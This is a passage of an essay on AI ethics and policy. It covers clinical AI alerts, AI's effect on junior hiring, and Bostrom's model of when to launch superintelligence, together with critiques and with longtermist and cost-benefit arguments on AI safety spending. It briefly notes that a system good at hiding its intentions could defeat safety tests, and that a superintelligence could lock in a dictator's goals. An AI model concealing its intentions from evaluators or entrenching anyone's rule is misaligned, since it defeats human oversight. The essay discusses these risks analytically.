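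The infant's doctor, Njeri, has also taken him on as a patient and may not abandon him. But this special duty binds her much more than it binds a health ministry deciding what to fund. Apart from such duties, we seem to prioritize identified people more for their visibility than for their need. The infant became visible because his family brought him to a clinic with this software and a reporter heard about him.

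In Penda's 2025 study, the AI Consult tool also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, so researchers could see what advice it would have given. It raised several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain, but the clinician could not see them, and the patient died. Korom and colleagues think the alerts might have prevented the death. The patient's need was just as great even though, when Penda divided its clinicians, nobody could have known who the patient would be or whether the tool worked well enough to give to everyone.

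Giving priority to identified people would do little for present people as a group. A future AI might cure some patients who are alive now, but we can't say which ones. To a developer deciding when to release a system, they are nearly as anonymous as patients who will be born in 2080.

### People who bear costs without using the product

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. That is about 15 per cent of the world's population. A developer that consults only its own customers leaves out most people alive today, including some its decisions harm. People can have claims on a developer even if they have never used a chatbot. Data labellers, who sort and rate the examples used in training, can claim fair pay and protection from disturbing material. People who live near data centres can object to pollution and to pressure on local power and water.

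Young workers may be losing out on a larger scale. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American employees and divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

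Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think it is too early to blame AI for the relative decline in junior hiring, because the jobs most exposed to AI are often jobs that people can do from home. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated the effects of remote work and AI together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also counts against AI, since the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* pointed out.

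Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to both points. In their data, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, or 15 points after adjusting for remote work. They suspect that the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements rather than payrolls. On timing, they argue that exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and by November 2022 had only returned to their earlier relative position, before falling well below it.

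Education is a harder problem for the AI explanation, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate to about 9 points. Adjusting for remote work and interest rates as well lowers it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. These adjustments may remove some of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn in formal education. But a national survey also shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which supports the AI explanation because remote work alone would not predict that pattern. AI has probably contributed, but the 19 per cent gap does not measure how much, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it does.

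The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. A graduate who never gets an interview can't tell whether AI, remote work or a weak market was responsible, and neither can the developer. Even if AI caused half the gap, nobody could list the people to compensate. Young workers could still claim something as a group, such as training or help finding a first job, without proving which of them would otherwise have been hired.

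## How much risk should present people accept to get advanced AI sooner?

A superintelligence that could stop ageing would give present people centuries of extra life, a far larger benefit than they get from a chatbot that improves a clinic's notes or a pupil's English. Someone who stood to gain that much might reasonably run a large risk for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how large, counting only people who already exist. This is a departure for him, as he is best known for arguing, in "Astronomical Waste" and later papers, that the size of the future can make even very long delays worthwhile.

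Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may sensibly choose an operation that could kill him this week, because the disease will probably kill him within months. Without some medical revolution, everyone now alive will die, and about 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom therefore sees a choice between two dangerous options.

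### Now or never

Suppose we must either launch a superintelligence today or never build one. A person's yearly chance of dying is m0 without superintelligence and m1 after a successful launch. If that chance stays constant, her remaining life expectancy in years is 1 divided by it, so a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of dying means 40 more years on average. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life without superintelligence and after a successful launch, respectively.

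Without a launch, she can expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x gives her (1 − x) × q1/m1. The launch is better for her if

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. He assumes that after a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone would have the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If life were longer but no better, the highest acceptable risk of death from the launch would be 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if those years were also twice as good.

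### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability p, and research reduces this risk at a continuous yearly rate k. A short wait lowers the risk by kp per year, which adds kp/m1 expected years of life. But each year of waiting also carries a chance m0 of dying before the launch and missing a prize worth (1 − p)/m1 years. The person also lives through the wait itself, which adds one year for every year of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

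1 + kp/m1 > m0(1 − p)/m1.

Multiplying both sides by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives p > (m0 − m1)/(k + m0). The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to this value, or immediately if it is already lower.

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, k is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. With Bostrom's mortality figures, life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19 per cent. That takes 9.4 years, which matches the formula in his appendix and his table. Life expectancy is 700 years with an immediate launch and about 910 with this wait. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to about 0.3 per cent, but 71 per cent of people would die before the launch, so life expectancy would be only about 430 years.

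The same rule gives very different waits at other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. When research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that people do better to accept it while they are still alive. When research is very fast, the risk is mostly gone after a year or two. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best wait peaks at just under ten years, which happens if the risk falls by roughly 8 per cent a year. Only much higher starting risks justify waiting for decades. If the risk starts at 99 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 35.5 years.

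In the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people who repeated the calculation every year would not put off the launch forever, as one reader feared in a comment on the online version. The rule sets a level of risk rather than a number of years, so the remaining wait shrinks as research lowers the risk. Bostrom does think endless postponement could happen if the people in charge are never very old or very ill, because each new group may prefer to leave the launch to its successors.

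### The cost of a year's delay

A simpler comparison needs no assumptions about life expectancy. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore saves more present lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. The true break-even point is probably lower, because even a successful superintelligence would not prevent every death.

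For example, a one-year delay that cut the risk from 10 to 8 per cent would prevent 164 million expected deaths. At most 62 million people would die because of the delay, so it is clearly worthwhile for present people. A ten-year delay that cut the risk by the same amount could lead to as many as 620 million deaths. On this count, it would be warranted only if superintelligence would have saved fewer than about a quarter of those people.

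Counting lives treats the death of a 90-year-old as equal to the death of a child. This makes sense if a superintelligence would have given both of them another thousand years. If it would only have cured diseases and given each person who died during a year's delay another ten years, the delay would mean losing 620 million years of life. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent, in expectation, to 82 million people losing an average of 40 years each, or about 3.3 billion years. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by only a fifth of a percentage point.

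These death figures also show a weakness in Bostrom's timing rule. About 62 million people, or 0.76 per cent of the population, die each year, but he sets m0 at 2.5 per cent, more than three times as high. He gets this figure by assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying every year. That assumption gives the right life expectancy but puts far too many deaths in the next few years, because most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now.

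Life expectancy is the right figure for choosing between launching now and never launching. The best time to launch depends on how many people die during each year of waiting, because everyone who survives until a successful launch gets the same long life. If 1.8 billion of the people now alive die by 2050, their average death rate until then is about 1 per cent a year. Setting m0 to 1 per cent changes the result of the earlier calculation from a launch after nine years at 19 per cent risk to one after about 17 years at about 8 per cent. When the starting risk is 20 per cent, the change is even larger, from a wait of eight months with Bostrom's figures to more than eight years. His reasoning still holds after this correction, but his conclusion that most waits should be short becomes much weaker.

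### Impatience, caution and wealth

Bostrom's basic model gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Many people care less about distant years, so he also works out what they should want, without judging whether such impatience is defensible. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years at full weight, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The threshold for launching now rather than never then falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on people giving full weight to centuries they may have trouble imagining. In the main example, the same discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

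Impatience shortens the wait if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because waiting then postpones the better years. If a year of life after the launch would be twice as good, the wait in the main example is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, 6.7 years at 3 per cent and 5.7 years at 5 per cent. However good that life would be, people should not always launch immediately, because the more valuable it is, the more reason they have to wait if waiting improves their chances of getting it. At a 3 per cent discount rate, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34 per cent.

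Most people are also cautious with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He models this caution by assuming that the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics, so doubling the length less than doubles the value. With life twice as good and a 3 per cent discount rate, this assumption lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 25 to 21 per cent.

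That is rather mild caution. Without discounting, someone this cautious with 40 years left to live would accept a coin toss between immediate death and about 103 more years. Many people would surely refuse, and we probably can't infer how they would value a thousand years from estimates based on ordinary lifespans.

The economist Charles Jones examined caution about money in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on η, the rate at which extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is 2 or 3, wellbeing soon approaches a ceiling as income rises.

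A simplified, one-off version with invented figures illustrates the effect. Suppose people value a year of life at six times their yearly income, and an AI would make everyone fifty times richer if it did not kill them. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which they would still be better off on average, first if the AI only makes them richer, and then if it also doubles their remaining lifespan.

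| η | Fifty times richer | Fifty times richer and twice the lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 70% |
| 2 | 14% | 57% |
| 3 | 8% | 54% |

With η at 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 14 per cent, because it would add no more than a sixth to the value of each year of life. Each extra year, by contrast, is worth about as much as the last, unless people are also risk-averse about lifespan. Jones likewise found that people could tolerate much more risk if AI reduced mortality. The case for accepting a large risk therefore has to depend mainly on medicine. Comfortable people in rich countries would have little reason to risk their lives for more goods and services.

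### Testing first and pausing late

A fixed launch date makes little sense if developers can learn how dangerous their system is. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests to a version of the model in which the initial risk is unknown and may be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, with an average of 50. Whenever research has lowered the risk by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If a system were equally likely to have a risk of 80 per cent or 10 per cent, a single pass would raise the probability that it has the lower risk from 50 to about 82 per cent.

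Developers should launch early if a system repeatedly passes safety tests and keep working on it if it repeatedly fails. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, they shorten the wait by two years but slightly increase the risk. Bostrom acknowledges that tests help only if developers are willing to act on a bad result.

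The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Until a superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects safety to improve quickly at first, then more slowly as researchers run out of easier problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 per cent a year for the following year, which would take it from 50 to about 26 per cent. If the system existed today and the rate fell to 5 per cent a year after that, the best pause would last 1.3 years.

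He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers could choose when the system became available, it would often be best to build it quickly and then pause before launching it. For example, suppose the system is due in five years, with a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year in the meantime. Present people would do best if developers could build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

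Bostrom assumed these rates of progress without measuring them. Researchers might learn much less from a system that is good at hiding its intentions, or find that running it for tests is dangerous. The strategy also works only if someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals, but he says leads are currently only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would outlast them, and rushing to build the system might leave no lead at all. Rivals or governments would then have to agree to the pause.

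Bostrom also worries about agreements to pause AI development. A pause that came too early might make people less willing to accept one when it mattered. Governments might exempt military projects or push the work into secret programmes. Computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some are also reasons to prepare one before the system exists, while there is still time to negotiate.

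### Who should be in a hurry

An average hides large differences between present people. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the timing rule gives different results for people with different life expectancies. Someone with two years to live should want an immediate launch at any risk below about 82 per cent. Someone with ten years left should wait about four months, until the risk reaches 48 per cent. Someone with 70 years left should wait about 14 years, until it reaches 11 per cent. A healthy child should want to wait even longer, because the rule assumes a constant death rate and she is very unlikely to die in the next few decades.

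People who are poor or miserable also have reason to prefer an earlier date, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom points out that this view supports an earlier launch if we count the old and sick as worse off because they have little time left.

On another view, the young are worse off, because they have not yet had a full life. If 70 years are enough for anyone, the old have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose decades. The best launch date would then be significantly later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable after 70 mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even today, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most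 one month of a year to spend the rest in excellent health.

This is a good reply to the claim that 70 years are enough, but it does not settle how to weigh a patient who will die next year against a child who would have to share the risk of a launch that came too soon for her. The child might reasonably object to losing 70 years she would almost certainly have had, for the sake of a treatment that might not work.

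### The medical gains

The model's most important medical assumption is that a successful launch would end ageing for everyone. Bostrom told a reader that he had picked a life expectancy of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. The exact length has little effect on the first threshold, which would still be 90 per cent with a life expectancy of 400 years. Whether people would get the long life at all matters much more.

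If a successful superintelligence had only a one in ten chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and otherwise left life expectancy at 40, the expected lifespan after a successful launch would be 176 years. The highest risk at which a launch would still raise life expectancy would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. With a one in a hundred chance, it would be about 25 per cent. Similar sums apply if the treatment works but only some people get it. If only the richest 1 per cent got it, the average would still favour a launch at any risk below 25 per cent, although the other 99 per cent would be risking their lives for no benefit. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires benefited. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours.

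Medicine might also advance without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a much longer wait, because people could stay alive while researchers made AI safer. If, as soon as a superintelligence became available, deaths fell to the level he expects after its launch, the 1.3-year pause described above would grow to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years at a lower discount rate. Another reader fairly objected that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. Weaker AI systems may help develop new treatments, and any chance they will succeed is a reason for younger people to wait.

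The model also treats death as the worst outcome. One reader thought a superintelligence loyal to a few powerful people might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some lives after a launch could be worse than no life, the acceptable risk is lower than the formula implies. However, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and this possibility raises the acceptable risk.

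### Is a shared risk like surgery?

One reader tried to show that the now-or-never threshold has an appalling implication. In the model, launching AI with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom allows in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected fraction of people killed. Nearly everyone would reject the certain killing as mass murder, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the certain killing leaves survivors who can have children.

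Bostrom replied in the same discussion that he did not mean the now-or-never model to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and his later models include caution and discounting. His reply addresses the objection to the 97 per cent figure, but not the objection to the comparison behind it. Launching can still be the better choice under the later models at a risk of about 20 per cent, which would be equivalent to killing one person in five.

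His stronger reply was that we may have reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. For example, a surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in five, but may not kill one patient in five to harvest organs for the others. However, the surgeon's patients have agreed to the risk, while most of the people a company endangers by launching a superintelligence have not. The company is also doing more than allowing technology to advance.

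The mathematician Olle Häggström's central complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is that the paper never mentions consent, which he calls shockingly elitist. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but proposes that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that they would get it, because he thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

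Häggström cites no survey to support this guess, and people might answer differently if they or their parents were dying. But his objection does not depend on the exact percentage. A patient may refuse an operation that would increase his life expectancy, and his surgeon is not allowed to override him. Even a majority vote is a weak substitute for that right to refuse, since the minority would face the same danger.

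Defenders of speed can answer that nobody asked dying patients to agree to a delay either, and that if consent matters, it should count on both sides. But the cases are not quite parallel. We usually need people's permission to expose them to a serious risk of death, but we do not usually need permission from everyone who might have benefited before we decline to do something dangerous. People who refuse the risk therefore have a stronger claim than those who want to go ahead, though perhaps not an absolute one if the risk is tiny and the benefit enormous.

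When a reader made a similar objection, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but may still want someone to work out the odds. He said the same analysis could inform a decision about AI, whoever ought to make it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that a developer is not entitled to go ahead just because the result is favourable.

### What present people want besides a long life

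Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation ignores much of what ordinary people value. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. A view that counts only existing people can include these wishes, because existing people have them.

Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out. Grandparents may accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while young adults may want an earlier one to save their parents. This is plausible for living relatives, but no similar wish for an earlier launch offsets the wish to have descendants or to leave something behind. Häggström says that his concern for future generations falls outside Bostrom's analysis for this reason. Bostrom told Kulveit that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate study of how to minimise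 existential risk, which he had set aside for possible future work.

His general answer to such criticism is that he would not defend the narrow view as the whole of morality. It might be part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several theories share the vote. Philosophers often isolate one consideration to see what follows from it, and this one deserves attention because a great many people care more about their own survival and their families than about the distant future.

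Häggström is not satisfied with this defence. He insists that Bostrom must take responsibility for what he chose to study first, and he dreads the paper reaching policymakers. Kulveit expected people to quote it loosely in favour of acceleration, despite its qualifications. Oliver Habryka, another critic, complained that the paper calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding that this is true only on a view that disregards future people. The paper does say that it takes this view and that it recommends no particular policy. Still, a reader who remembered only the surgery comparison would miss how much the argument depends on leaving out future people.

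One reader tested how much the results change if present people are willing to make a modest sacrifice for later generations. Suppose the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. On Bostrom's figures, purely self-interested people should launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that, they would still expect 1,008 years and could wait 11 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

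Life expectancy changes slowly around its highest point, so present people can wait several years past their best launch date with a relatively small sacrifice. The reader described the method as crude, and a fixed sacrifice makes no sense when waiting brings no extra safety. But the same 10 per cent sacrifice delayed every launch in Bostrom's basic table by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20 years.

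## How much does counting future generations change the answer?

People who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations still put their own lives first. If they instead counted every possible future life as much as their own, their lifespans would hardly affect the best time to launch a superintelligence.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many possible lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

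Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because humanity would lose only a small part of its future to a delay but all of it to extinction. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, it would lose a billionth of that future to a one-year delay. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, as much as humanity would lose to ten million years of delay.

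When future generations also count, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with about three quarters of a percentage point when only present people count.

But even someone who counts all possible lives has no reason to wait if waiting doesn't reduce the total risk. Suppose a launch today carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and success would protect humanity from every other danger. Ten years of research would lower the risk from AI to 9 per cent, but there is a 2 per cent chance that a war or an engineered pandemic wipes everyone out in the meantime. Humanity's chance of survival is 90 per cent if the launch is today and about 89 per cent if it waits ten years, so an immediate launch is better for future generations too.

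The same paper also considers the view that only people who already exist matter. If none of them would live to see space settled, extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life. Bostrom thought this made extinction comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, a very important concern but not an overriding one. However, he gave at least a 1 per cent chance that new technology would keep some living people alive long enough to benefit from space settlement. They could then gain enormously, but only if both they and humanity survived. Anyone holding this view would therefore have to balance safety against speed, which Bostrom tries to do numerically in his 2026 paper.

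### The case for strong longtermism

Bostrom addressed his argument mainly to utilitarians. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill try to show that people with many other moral views should also give priority to the far future, which they define as roughly everything more than a century away. They ask how a society should spend money, and compare projects aimed at the far future with mosquito nets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000.

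Greaves and MacAskill's argument begins with the number of people who may live in the future. Ten billion lives per century for a million years, a typical lifespan for a mammal species, comes to 100 trillion. Space settlement or conscious computer programs could make the number vastly larger, and even a small chance of either greatly raises the expected number. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least a trillion trillion, but they also test their argument with much lower figures. *Summary*, Thornley's short account of their paper, shows that 100 trillion does not require much optimism, since a 0.1 per cent chance that ten billion people per century live on Earth for a billion years is enough to reach it.

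The next premise is that we can act now in ways that have lasting effects. Most effects of our actions probably fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", which tend to continue for a very long time once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Another is a world run by a superintelligence that can copy itself, watch everyone and never grow old. If a dictator gave such a system his own goals, his ideology could last for millions of years after his death. If we can change the probability of entering one of these states, the effects of our actions could last as long as the state does.

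They must also show that money can change these probabilities enough to matter. The table gives the expected number of lives saved per $100, based on their estimates. The "present people" column applies their risk reductions to the 8.2 billion people now alive and counts only deaths from extinction.

| $100 spent on | Present people | 100 trillion future lives | A million trillion | A trillion trillion |
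|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets (near-term effects) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding large asteroids | 0.000000002 | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.000002 | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 0.008 | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Asteroid detection has the best evidence, since astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often they hit the Earth. It does more good than mosquito nets for the same money only if a very large number of people will live in the future. AI safety does far better, but the figures for it are guesses. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred. They acknowledge that there is no hard evidence of how effective such spending is.

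The argument's last premise is about whose lives matter. The case for preventing extinction is much weaker under the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but failing to create a happy one is no loss. But if a superintelligence is going to rule a huge population either way, we can try to improve those lives without trying to create more of them. Most versions of the Asymmetry therefore still support work on AI, though narrow ones do so only to prevent miserable lives. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate of pure time preference, which discounts welfare just because it comes later, would defeat their argument.

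### How much to spend

On the same assumptions about AI safety, $1 billion would save about 82,000 people alive today in expectation, or one for every $12,000, if the catastrophe came soon enough to kill everyone now alive. That is three times the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets, but far less than rich countries pay per life saved through safety measures.

Economists use the value of a statistical life to measure what a society pays for safety. It is the sum the society spends to prevent one expected death, and economists infer it from choices about small risks. If people will pay $1,000 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, about the figure that American agencies use. At that value, an average American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's income, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death.

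Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses this figure to work out what share of national income should go towards preventing an AI catastrophe. If s is that share, his basic equation is

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1 per cent, and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, then the right-hand side is 0.018 and the best share is about 1.8 per cent.

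In the full model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Jones assumes that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending one year's national income would achieve half of that reduction. If only present people count, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. This falls to 8.3 per cent if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9 per cent if spending could eliminate at most a fifth of the risk.

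Jones then adds one future generation, as large as the present population. Each of its members counts for twice as much as an average living American, because that American is about 40 and has already lived half her life. The best share rises to 29.5 per cent. Because these inputs are uncertain, he also ran ten million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range around its original value. The average share was 8.1 per cent for present people and 18.4 per cent with the extra generation. The best share was zero in a third of the simulations for present people, mostly because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it, and in 15 per cent of those with the extra generation.

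These shares are hard to reconcile with the model's other figures, at least in the March 2025 version. Jones calculates that eliminating the avoidable half of the risk would be worth about 60 per cent of one year's income to each person. But spending 15.8 per cent of income a year for ten years adds up to 158 per cent of a year's income, and eliminates only two thirds of that half. The equation appears to count only one of the ten years of lost consumption. The next table shows the results when all ten years are counted and the other figures stay the same.

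| Best yearly share of GDP | Present people only | With one future generation |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's result, 1% risk | 15.8% | 29.5% |
| All ten years counted, 1% risk | None | About 5% |
| All ten years counted, 5% risk | About 8% | About 22% |

The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are probably too high as well. With the correction, the future generation matters more than it first seemed, because at a 1 per cent risk, counting it raises spending from nothing to 5 per cent. The size of the risk matters just as much. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, but these estimates were not specifically for the next ten years.

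Spending nothing is best in the corrected baseline because the model assumes that even the first dollars achieve very little. Its first $1 billion lowers the risk by about 0.00001 percentage points, while Greaves and MacAskill assume a reduction about 80 times as large. If a life is worth $7 million, spending $1 billion is worthwhile for the 340 million people in the United States if it lowers their risk of death by more than about 0.00004 percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is well above that threshold, but the model's is below it. Whether present people should pay for AI safety therefore depends largely on how much the cheapest and most promising research would achieve.

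### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of things a government could buy, including vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, work to prevent nuclear war, and AI safety research. They estimate that everything on the list would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

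Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of humanity, this reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, near the bottom of the official American range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount that by 7 per cent a year for ten years, as if every benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. The programme is therefore worth its cost even without counting benefits to future generations or the rest of the world.

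The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. For Americans now alive, the programme would still break even if the reduction were about 0.08 points. The AI part is easier to justify, because Shulman and Thornley allow only up to $10 billion for it. That spending would be worthwhile for living Americans if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by just 0.002 percentage points.

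Governments have not paid for safety on this scale. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones, agrees that society should invest much more, but doubts that the usual value of a life predicts what countries will spend to prevent extinction. She uses asteroid defence as a test. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion and halved the risk from dangerous asteroids. Over ten years, that prevents about 4,000 expected American deaths, at about $750,000 each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

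Perhaps people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths it would involve. Chevalier also suggests that they find it hard to judge very small probabilities, which seems more likely, since in one survey 60 per cent of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority. Each government also has a reason to leave spending on AI safety to others, even if its citizens care only about themselves, because a country that makes AI safer pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else.

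### Why delay is more divisive than spending

In principle, someone who counts all possible future lives should be willing to spend almost without limit to protect them. Shulman and Thornley say the longtermist argument goes too far here, because it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for vast underground refuges, and no democratic government could keep such a policy for long.

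In practice, they expect a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much. The best measures for saving people in the next decade are often the best for protecting later generations too. Further spending achieves less because the measures overlap. Suppose a dangerous engineered virus has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and then a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but the second one adopted removes only a quarter of a point.

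Refuges are an exception, because they would save very few people alive today but might allow humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley suggest paying for them with whatever people are willing to give for the sake of the future. If Americans gave an average of $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

The two views have no similar point of agreement on delay. People who count every future life may want to keep waiting after the easiest safety problems are solved, because they value even a tiny further reduction in risk more than avoiding another year's wait, while those who count only the living want the wait to end much sooner. A government can spread the cost of safety research over many taxpayers, and take more from the rich, but it cannot compensate a patient who dies during a delay. Shulman and Thornley count lost cures among the burdens that very cautious technology rules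 would impose on present people.

### Can anyone predict effects that far ahead?

Some advocates of faster AI development reject all calculations about the distant future. They argue that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, and that nobody would start a ruinous war because of its supposed benefits over the next billion years. In their view, we can predict effects well enough to count them only for people who are alive now or will be born soon.

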